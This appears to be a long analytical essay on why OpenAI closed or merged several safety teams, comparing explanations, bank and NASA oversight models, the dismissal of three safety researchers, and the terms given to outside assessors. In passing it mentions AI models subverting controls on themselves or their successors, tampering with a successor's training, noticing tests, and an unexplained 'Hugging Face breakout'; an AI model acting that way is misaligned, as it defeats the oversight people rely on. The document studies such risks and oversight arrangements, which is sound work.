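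Some of the start dates are approximate. The Model Behavior team contributed to GPT-4, which came out in March 2023, so it probably lasted more than two years. OpenAI announced Preparedness in October 2023, but Obsolete dates the team to December, when OpenAI published its first rules for catastrophic risk. AGI Readiness was largely a new name for Brundage's Policy Research team, so its start date is unclear.

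### Teams built around one person

All five changes happened around the time a leader resigned or took another job. If the teams depended on their leaders, each team should have struggled when its leader lost influence and closed soon after the leader left.

Superalignment closed within days of its two leaders' resignations. Kahn reports that one of them, Sutskever, had no part in directing the team after November 2023, and most of Kahn's sources thought its compute shortage got worse from then on. Mission Alignment began as a job for Achiam alone, so it is not surprising that the team ended when he took another job.

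But other safety groups lost their leaders and carried on. Preparedness continued after losing two heads, and then through almost a year without a known one. When Andrea Vallone resigned as head of the model policy team, OpenAI said it was looking for a replacement. Her team would report directly to the head of Safety Systems in the meantime, according to WIRED's *A Research Leader Behind ChatGPT’s Mental Health Work Is Leaving OpenAI*.

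OpenAI needed these groups' work to launch its models, but it could launch a model without Brundage's policy papers or Achiam's views on international security. A leader's departure seems to end a team mainly when nobody else in the company depends on the team's work.

It is also unclear whether the leaders moved before or after the company decided what to do with their teams. Sutskever, Leike and Brundage resigned, but Jang, Achiam and Scandinaro took other jobs at OpenAI. The company may have decided to break up or merge a team first and then found its leader another job, in which case the leader's move wouldn't explain the decision.

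People can also resign for ordinary reasons, such as having enough money to leave even a job they like. Forlini (2026), in *Long-time OpenAI exec Brad Lightcap is leaving the ChatGPT maker*, cites two former employees who said many people had made about $10 million each from OpenAI's buyouts of staff shares.

### Moving the work to the people who build models

OpenAI has most often given integration as its reason for ending these teams. If this was the real reason, staff would probably have moved to groups that train models, and OpenAI would probably have broken up mainly teams whose work could change a model.

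Model Behavior is the clearest case. Its researchers joined post-training, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI reorganizes research team behind ChatGPT’s personality*, and OpenAI still recruits for similar work there. Superalignment fits in part, because OpenAI assigned the team's work to the research division but did not say how many of the 25 members continued to work on alignment. Preparedness also fits if the Financial Times was right that OpenAI gave the team's work to people in existing teams.

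The benefit of working beside the engineers who train models does not explain why the two policy teams ended, because someone who advises a board on regulation gains little from it. OpenAI moved AGI Readiness's economists to the chief economist, who works in the department that deals with governments and the public. Rosie Campbell looked for a place at OpenAI to continue her policy research and found none. Achiam's next job was to study the future, and OpenAI did not say what roles his colleagues took.

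Only a year or so earlier, OpenAI had moved in the opposite direction, bringing specialists together on the assumption that they would do better work that way. It launched Superalignment in July 2023 with its existing alignment researchers and people from other teams. It then set up Preparedness to "tightly connect" the assessment of models' capabilities with other tests and internal red teaming.

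OpenAI may have learned from experience that central teams worked badly, which would be a good reason to change course. Altman and Brockman's reply to Leike, which called for a tight feedback loop, is some evidence for this. But they did not say what Superalignment had done badly, and by Kahn's account the team never had the resources needed for a fair test of the approach.

### Commercial pressure

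One version of the commercial explanation is that OpenAI got rid of people who slowed down or criticised its products. If so, the teams with the most power to delay a launch should have been most at risk. Another version is that OpenAI neglected or cut anything that did not help it make money or beat its rivals. In that case, it should have treated unprofitable products much as it treated the policy teams.

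The best evidence that commercial priorities mattered is that managers refused the Superalignment team's requests for compute before OpenAI disbanded the team, even though the company had publicly promised it compute. Kahn's sources did not say how often managers refused other teams' requests, so some of the refusals may reflect a general shortage.

OpenAI was later more generous to its video app, Sora, despite the app's uncertain prospects. Thurrott quotes a Wall Street Journal report that some employees were surprised by how much computing power the company put into Sora without clear evidence of demand. OpenAI had more chips by then, so the comparison is not exact, but the company still spent heavily on work that might not pay off.

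Policy work could also get in the way of OpenAI's lobbying. Daniel Kokotajlo, the former governance researcher, told Goldman that in 2022 the plan had been for AI companies to evaluate long-term risks, make voluntary commitments, and use the results as a template for regulation. He called OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, the California safety bill, "in some sense" a betrayal of that plan. OpenAI broke up AGI Readiness two months later. Brundage wanted more regulation than OpenAI did, but there is no direct evidence that OpenAI broke up his team because of this.

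The first version, that executives wanted to remove obstacles to launches, has a serious problem because the teams OpenAI closed could hardly delay anything. AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment only gave advice, and OpenAI had overruled Model Behavior's warning about GPT-4o. The company kept running the tests for catastrophic risk, which can stop a release, and acted on them when it slowed work on Astra in August 2026.

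Closing the small teams would not have saved much money either. Mission Alignment had at most seven people, or about one for every 640 employees OpenAI had in March 2026.

The second version fits better. CTech reports that by August 2026 OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $40 billion, against an estimated $47 billion for Anthropic, and that OpenAI was preparing to sell shares to the public. Executives under that sort of pressure can neglect a policy team without disliking it, just because they are busy with something else when its leader leaves.

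### Kokotajlo's count of safety staff

In August 2024 Kokotajlo told Goldman that OpenAI had employed about 30 people on issues related to AGI safety and that about 16 were left. Goldman describes AGI safety as techniques for keeping a future AGI from causing a catastrophe, so the count seems to exclude most people working on the safety of current models.

Goldman's article does not list the 30 or explain how Kokotajlo counted them. He had left OpenAI four months earlier, but he still had friends doing this work there, and they may have helped him keep track.

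Kokotajlo's figures imply about 14 departures, which is plausible. Goldman names 10 people who left, and the total would be 12 if Kokotajlo also counted himself and William Saunders, a former colleague who joined him in criticising OpenAI's position on SB 1047.

The starting figure of 30 is harder to accept. Kahn reported that Superalignment alone still had about 25 members when OpenAI told them the team was closing, after both leaders and several researchers had left. That leaves room for very few people from other teams in Kokotajlo's total. He may have left out some members of Superalignment or defined the work more narrowly. The percentage depends heavily on this choice. If 45 people had met the definition, the same 14 departures would have been a loss of 31%, not 47%.

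The estimate also counts only people who left, not new researchers OpenAI hired, and it ends in August 2024, before the three small teams closed or merged.

Kokotajlo linked the departures to the company's shift towards products. He could not speak for everyone who left, but suspected that they shared his view that OpenAI was fairly close to AGI and not ready for it. He also described a "chilling effect" on staff who wanted to publish research about AGI's risks, and said the communications and lobbying departments had increasing influence over what was appropriate to publish. Two months later, Brundage, who was less hostile to OpenAI, also complained about publishing constraints, which gives some support to this part of Kokotajlo's account.

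If Kokotajlo is right, many safety researchers quit OpenAI before it closed any of the three small teams, because commercial pressure led them to expect that the company would ignore their work.

OpenAI sent Goldman a statement, which she added the day after publication. The company said it was proud of how capable and safe its systems were, and agreed that rigorous debate about risks was crucial. In the parts she quotes, OpenAI did not dispute the count or give its own, although it had the personnel records. This is only weak evidence that the estimate was roughly right, because companies often decline to discuss staffing.

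Goldman also mentions prominent researchers, including Andrew Ng, Fei-Fei Li and Yann LeCun, who considered fears of AGI overhyped and thought it was decades away. If they were right, the departures mattered little, but just as many people left. Their timescale looks far too long now that Astra has crossed OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks.

### A company that reorganises everything

OpenAI closes product units too. On 24 March 2026 it announced the end of the Sora app, six months after launch. It also said it would not support video generation in ChatGPT and would stop trying to handle customers' purchases, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the Sora team would work on longer-term projects such as robots, and that OpenAI planned to combine ChatGPT's desktop app, the coding tool Codex and its web browser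 into one program. Fidji Simo, who then ran the applications business, had told staff that spreading itself across too many apps was slowing OpenAI down.

The next closure, that of OpenAI for Science, looked even more like those of the safety teams. The company had announced OpenAI for Science in September 2025. WIRED's *OpenAI Executive Kevin Weil Is Leaving the Company* reports that Weil, its head, wrote on his last day, in April, that it was "being decentralized into other research teams". OpenAI also closed its main product, Prism, a web workspace for scientists that had launched in January, and moved Prism's team of about 10 to Codex. Bill Peebles, the head of Sora, announced his departure the same day as Weil, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Former Product Chief and Sora Head Leave Company* (2026).

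In both cases OpenAI closed a unit, moved its people to other work and lost the unit's leader. Prism lasted about three months, the Sora app six and OpenAI for Science seven, while the safety teams Superalignment and Mission Alignment lasted 10 and 16. So a short life is not in itself a sign that OpenAI disliked a team's work.

Growth also leads to reorganization. OpenAI had about 4,500 employees in March 2026 and planned to have about 8,000 by the end of the year, according to a Financial Times report cited by Tetley (2026). That would mean a net gain of nearly 400 people a month. A company growing this fast has to keep creating departments and putting experienced managers over its early staff. Something like this happened to AGI Readiness when OpenAI hired a chief economist and moved Brundage's economists under him.

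However, growth should also make small teams easier to keep. A company that can add 400 people in a month can afford to keep seven working on its mission. Rapid growth explains changes of manager much better than it explains why nobody takes over tasks such as advising the board on readiness for AGI.

The timing also counts against this explanation. Simo told employees to pause "side quests" in March 2026, when AGI Readiness, Model Behavior and Mission Alignment were already gone. Of the five teams, only Preparedness changed after that. OpenAI may have had the same priorities earlier, but the drive for focus that ended Sora and Prism came too late to explain why the three small teams ended.

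OpenAI also explained its product closures better than its closure of Mission Alignment. Sora used a lot of computing power and did not make a profit, and the company wanted to concentrate on coding and business customers. Even people who disagree with closing Sora can see what OpenAI gave up and what it hoped to gain. When OpenAI closed Mission Alignment, it said the members would do similar work elsewhere, so it was not clear whether the company had given anything up.

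Sora's closure also complicates the commercial explanation. Axios notes that the app had drawn complaints about deepfakes and unauthorised videos of public figures, and that closing it removed a source of legal risk before the share sale. Investor pressure can therefore lead a company to drop a risky product as well as to neglect the people who warn about risks.

Testing whether constant reorganisation explains the closures would require comparing closure rates for safety and product teams across the whole company. Sora and Prism are well known because OpenAI closed them, while ChatGPT and Codex kept growing. If OpenAI closed half its safety teams and a tenth of its product teams, constant reorganisation would be a poor explanation, even if the company had also closed several products. Outsiders don't have the figures to make this comparison.

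### The limits of the evidence

Five cases, one of them disputed, are too few to tell four overlapping explanations apart. Brundage, for example, left partly because of constraints on publishing. If those constraints came from commercial caution, three of the explanations would be true at once: commercial pressure helped drive out a leader, his exit gave OpenAI an occasion to close the team, and the company divided the team's work in a reorganisation that was already partly under way.

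The cases are also not fully independent. Mark Chen announced both the Model Behavior merger and the July 2026 reorganisation, and gave similar reasons each time. They may reflect how one executive likes to organise research more than they reflect the company as a whole.

Press coverage also favours endings. OpenAI announced Superalignment and Preparedness itself, partly to recruit for them, but AGI Readiness and Model Behavior have no widely reported start date. Their endings became news through journalists or departing staff, and NBC DFW attributed the news about AGI Readiness to the team's head. Journalists rarely report that a team such as model policy kept working after its leader resigned, so a list of safety teams compiled from the news will overrepresent those that closed.

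News of a closure can spread faster than the correction. OECD's *OpenAI Disbands AI Risk Oversight Team Amid Safety Concerns and Past Incident* (2026) states as fact that OpenAI dissolved Preparedness. It is an entry in a public database of AI incidents and hazards, which has no reason to record the founding of a safety team. The entry's summary is AI-generated, and it dates from 16 August, two days before the company denied the report.

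Journalists also disagree about which closures belong together. In July 2026 The Next Web listed Superalignment, AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment. A month later it called Preparedness the third safety structure OpenAI had taken apart, a count that left out Mission Alignment. CTech described AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment as predecessors of Preparedness, although Preparedness is older than Mission Alignment. The teams did different work, but such lists make it look as if OpenAI kept closing the same team under new names.

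Nearly everyone who has explained the closures has an interest in how the closures are seen. OpenAI was preparing to sell shares. Leike, who told the Financial Times in August 2026 that the company was ignoring safety in favour of shiny products, works for Anthropic, its closest competitor. Platformer, which broke the news about Mission Alignment, discloses that its writer's boyfriend also works at Anthropic, though OpenAI confirmed the main facts of the story.

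OpenAI also changed how it described Mission Alignment's purpose. *OpenAI disbands mission alignment team* (Ropek, 2026) quotes an earlier company description of the team's job as keeping its AI systems "safe, trustworthy, and consistently aligned with human values". OpenAI later called the team's work a "support function", which made the closure sound like a much smaller loss.

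## Does it matter whether this work has its own team?

How much OpenAI lost by closing these teams depends on what a separate team can do that the same people can't do inside a group that builds models. It doesn't depend on whether OpenAI had good reasons for closing them.

### The case for working inside model-building groups

People who shape or test a model need its training data, its reward scores and its checkpoints (versions saved during training). The group that runs the training already has these, but a company can also give access to people who report to someone else. OpenAI has agreed to give some of this access to METR, an outside nonprofit. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes terms under which METR can sample checkpoints, training records and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. An internal team with its own head could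 be given that much access too, so belonging to the training group mainly saves the time it takes to negotiate.

Early influence is a stronger reason. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, because the problem arose much earlier in development. A model can do harm while only the company's staff are using it, for example by tampering with its successor's training. Some risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of the model. And a model may notice that it is being tested. Someone who first sees the model a week before launch will miss most of these problems.

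Apollo made this argument for involving outsiders early, so it doesn't show that safety staff have to report to a research executive. The safety documentation that OpenAI proposed in September for large training runs could involve reviewers from any department.

Embedding this work in other teams may also help warnings reach engineers. The Next Web points out that a central risk team can become a place where people file warnings and nobody acts on them. But the people in charge did hear a warning about the April 2025 GPT-4o update, so a more direct way to reach them would not have helped.

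### The case for a separate team

The main argument for a separate team is independence, but a team gains little independence from having its own name and leader. Superalignment and the Model Behavior team had both, yet research managers still controlled Superalignment's chips, and the Model Behavior team could not stop a launch. To be independent, a team needs a budget that the people it criticises can't cut, and someone above those people who will listen to it.

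A separate team might also see risks as a whole. The Next Web wrote that after OpenAI split up Preparedness, no single team held "the whole picture", though OpenAI denies disbanding the team. The same article reports that the Hugging Face breakout went on for months before anyone caught it. Preparedness existed during those months. This doesn't prove that Preparedness failed, because watching the test environments may have been another group's job, but a team with a broad remit can evidently miss a large problem.

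When something goes wrong, regulators, reporters and staff can hold a named team to account. This is a good argument for naming someone, but that person doesn't need a department. OpenAI could address most of this concern without changing the organisation by naming the research leaders who report to Saachi Jain and the person who decided to slow work on Astra.

Separate teams are most useful for slow or unwelcome research. A manager with a model to finish has little reason to pay for a study of labour markets in 2035, and even less if the results might embarrass the company. Brundage's team gave people time for such work, but he left partly because they were not free to publish it. Still, Rosie Campbell's failed search for a similar job suggests that without a separate team, people may not be able to do the work at all.

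### Lessons from banks and the space shuttle

Many banks divide responsibility for risk into "three lines of defence". The first line is the people who run the business and take its risks. The second is risk and compliance specialists, who advise and challenge the first. The third is internal audit, which checks whether the other two are doing their jobs and reports to the board.

Jonas Schuett applies the model to AI developers in *Three lines of defense against risks from AI* (2023). Research and product teams would form the first line, and risk specialists the second. He argues that it could help a company find risks that nobody is covering, and help its board oversee management.

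Under this model, a company needs both embedded and separate staff. The Model Behavior team did first-line work when it shaped ChatGPT's answers and second-line work when it tested HH. The merger moved both jobs into post-training. The company's clearest second line is Safety Systems, but its head reports to Mia Glaese, who is also responsible for research. OpenAI has not described an internal audit team for AI risk. Such a team would most naturally report to the board's Safety and Security Committee.

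The comparison with banks is limited because banks have regulators who inspect their controls and decades of data on how often borrowers default, while AI developers have much less of either. The three lines model also fits AGI Readiness and Mission Alignment poorly, because much of their work concerned the world outside the company. And the model didn't reliably protect banks. In 2013 Britain's Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards concluded that it had created a false sense of security, partly because risk and audit staff lacked the standing to challenge the people who brought in the money. Superalignment seems to have had a similar problem when it struggled to get chips after Sutskever lost influence.

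NASA is a closer comparison for decisions to launch. On 1 February 2003 the space shuttle Columbia broke up as it returned to Earth, killing all seven astronauts. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. Engineers wanted pictures of the wing while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers did not obtain them.

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) found that engineers had to prove the shuttle was unsafe, when managers should have wanted proof that it was safe. NASA's safety staff also got their funding from the programmes they were supposed to check. The board recommended an independent technical authority that would control the shuttle's technical requirements and every exception to them. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or cost.

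NASA already had a safety office at headquarters, set up after the loss of the shuttle Challenger in 1986. The board recommended going much further by giving independent engineers funding and the power to refuse.

OpenAI made a similar mistake with HH when it let good trial results outweigh the doubts of experienced testers. Its 30-minute rule for security alarms reverses the burden of proof. But the chief executive or his designee still makes the final decision on a launch, and the chief executive is also responsible for revenue and release dates. The Columbia board wanted to separate those responsibilities.

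The shuttle comparison is weaker for a chatbot's everyday behaviour. The shuttle had written engineering requirements, and its designers had not meant foam to come off and hit it. Nobody can write an equally exact limit for how warm a chatbot may be. An outside authority that had to approve every change of tone would also be very slow for a product that OpenAI updates several times a year. NASA also had a headquarters outside the shuttle programme. At OpenAI, nearly everyone below the board depends on the same few models, so the nearest equivalent is the nonprofit's committee.

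### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

Other leading laboratories don't keep this work entirely separate from research either. *Claude's Character* (2024) explains that Anthropic trains its model's personality as part of alignment fine-tuning, so behaviour design there is closely tied to model training. Anthropic has also had a separate Societal Impacts research team, which works with its policy staff. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rulebook for catastrophic risk, created the post of Responsible Scaling Officer. In 2024 Anthropic gave the job to Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, so the role has a named owner, but one who is hardly separate from research. *Taking a responsible path to AGI* (2025) describes an AGI Safety Council at Google DeepMind, led by its chief AGI scientist, Shane Legg. That council recommends safety measures and works with a Responsibility and Safety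 Council, then chaired by the chief operating officer and a senior director of responsibility. OpenAI's choice of a research executive to oversee safety is therefore not unusual, though job titles and councils reveal little about whose view prevails in a disagreement.

### Different work needs different arrangements

The case for doing the work inside post-training is strongest for behaviour design, because it works through examples and rewards. The merger was therefore reasonable, as long as someone outside the group does the final check before launch, since post-training staff have spent months on the model and their managers want to release it.

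Risk assessment is harder to assign to a team because it combines measurement with judgement. An engineer who knows the model well is the best person to find out whether it can break into a server. But someone who won't lose a bonus or a promotion if the launch is delayed should decide whether the safeguards are good enough. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group partly separates the two jobs, but it depends on the company's leadership.

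Policy research gains the least from being embedded in other teams. A post-training team has no use for a paper on chip exports, and no launch depends on one. Policy research can sit in a policy department, as Strategic Futures does, but then it competes with lobbying. Some of it can also move to universities or nonprofits, as Brundage's did. But outsiders lose access to unreleased models and internal plans, so a company that wants advice about its own readiness still needs someone inside with time to give it.

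### The dismissals of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Embedding safety researchers in other teams works only if they can tell their managers things the managers don't want to hear. OpenAI's dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni made some people doubt that its safety staff can do this.

The Wall Street Journal reported the dismissals on 1 October. OpenAI said at the time that the three had mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures, according to Forlini's *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (2026). The researchers published their open letter a week later. The next day OpenAI replied on X that an investigation had found violations of "clear policies on handling sensitive information". *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press report carried by ABC News, also quotes the company as saying the firings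 "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct but gave no specific reasons. It did not connect the dismissals with METR or with the Hugging Face investigation.

The researchers gave different accounts of why OpenAI fired them. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. He said that talking to METR was his job. According to Forlini, he also said that OpenAI's head of safety had told him they no longer trusted him, and that a security guard took his badge and walked him out. Wang said she was told the reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired all three for putting safety ahead of the company's near-term interests.

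These accounts may be compatible with OpenAI's. Unauthorised messages to METR and access to an executive's inbox could both count as mishandling information, and a company may withhold details to protect former employees or itself. OpenAI also has real secrets to keep. But it calls the policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues say they were unfinished at the time. Without seeing the policies or the messages, outsiders can't tell who is right.

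Balesni's work shows why the line is hard to draw. He was trying to get several AI companies to commit to keeping their models' reasoning readable by people or monitoring systems, and he could hardly negotiate that without discussing OpenAI's position with outsiders, including people at rival companies. He says he removed sensitive details before sharing material, checked with his managers, and coordinated with board members and senior executives. If his account is accurate, an employee could have every informal sign of approval and still lose his job, though OpenAI may have had a good reason to fire him if he has left something out.

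There is no public evidence that any of the three lost their job for opposing a launch. The Pacing the Frontier petition and Achiam's thread about the subpoenas suggest that OpenAI tolerates some public disagreement. But the dismissals raise doubts about how freely safety staff can share information with outsiders, which is much closer to the daily work of someone who deals with an evaluator than opposing a launch is.

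Wang warned remaining staff that people who raise concerns or work closely with outside safety groups "could be next, without being told why". Her warning may be too strong, since she had an obvious reason to see the case that way. But staff could become more careful even if they don't accept it, because they know three colleagues lost their jobs and don't know exactly what those colleagues did wrong.

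A separate safety department would not necessarily have protected them. Korbak says the head of safety delivered the news herself. A department head who reported directly to Altman could have done the same. A written rule about outside contacts would have helped more, and so would a right to appeal to the board's committee before a dismissal took effect.

Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to keep working with outside auditors, not to make its frontier models harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with safety organisations. They also asked for the letter to circulate widely inside the company. There is no public sign that OpenAI has reinstated any of the three or explained the violations in detail, or that the board's committee has reviewed the case.

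### What the outside assessors can see and publish

NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) compares the November programme with Altman's September promise of "employee-like access" for independent evaluators. Korbak called that promise "just an awkward overpromise". Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI was voluntarily giving credible groups any access, but agreed that the terms fell short of Altman's promise.

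The four groups have quite different jobs.

| Assessor | What it examines | Main terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them or on their successors, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months; two public reports |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far | Sets its own priorities within that run; a further test of monitors is preliminarily agreed |
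| Transluce | OpenAI's own alignment tests for faults such as deception and manipulation | Six weeks from early December; takes no payment |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Main audience is OpenAI's own researchers |

Goodfire is the least like an auditor. It helps OpenAI's researchers find and fix problems, which Mowshowitz thinks looks a lot like contract work. It could still make models safer, but its role is closer to an embedded team's than an independent judge's. METR, Apollo and Transluce are better placed to contradict the company.

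Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the fullest account of the conditions. Transluce's staff can read models' raw reasoning and review selected internal tests, many transcripts and safety documentation. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, but it may publish what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. That gives OpenAI a reason to agree to reasonable requests, since refusing them could look bad.

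Conversations with staff are more restricted. According to NPR, Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive with an employee who contacts them but is not on a pre-approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seemed to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none had access to OpenAI's internal Slack. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. An employee with a serious worry would therefore have to let the company know about the conversation, only weeks after three colleagues lost their jobs in a dispute partly about outside contacts.

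OpenAI can also ask for redactions. Under Apollo's terms, as Mowshowitz quotes them, OpenAI can't have a finding removed simply because it is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. But confidential material may include the evidence for a conclusion, so readers could learn that Apollo found a problem without being able to judge how serious it was. Apollo also can't publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so.

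This kind of approval has a precedent in METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which the participating companies decided what non-public information METR could disclose.

Transluce also can't publish results about models that only OpenAI's staff use. Apollo argues for embedded evaluators on the grounds that some of the worst risks may come from such models, so the public will learn least from Transluce about one of the most important subjects. However, the Safety and Security Committee will receive all its findings, unredacted. This may be the most useful part of the arrangement, because directors who otherwise depend on managers for information will get a report that those managers could not edit.

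Delays are easier to defend than redactions. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI asks in its September principles for time to fix the problems assessors find before the findings are published. Security researchers commonly give companies time to repair a flaw that criminals could use. That reason is much weaker if an assessor finds, say, that OpenAI's tests for deception are poor. A long delay could also mean that the model is already on sale when the public learns of the problem.

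The first serious dispute was over scope. In early December Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training", according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026). Researchers at Nightingale said the limits could prevent Apollo from reaching a definite conclusion. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI called Apollo's claim a mischaracterisation.

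Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had announced a much broader investigation into whether training rewards subversion, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when staff use the models, and whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable. Access to part of one training run might be enough to answer the first question for that run, but it could not show what models do when OpenAI's staff use them. Apollo and OpenAI may still settle this, since the pilot has months left and OpenAI always described the work as having two stages.

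OpenAI has not said that the assessors can delay a launch. None of them has the job AGI Readiness had of asking whether governments and the public are ready for what the company is building.
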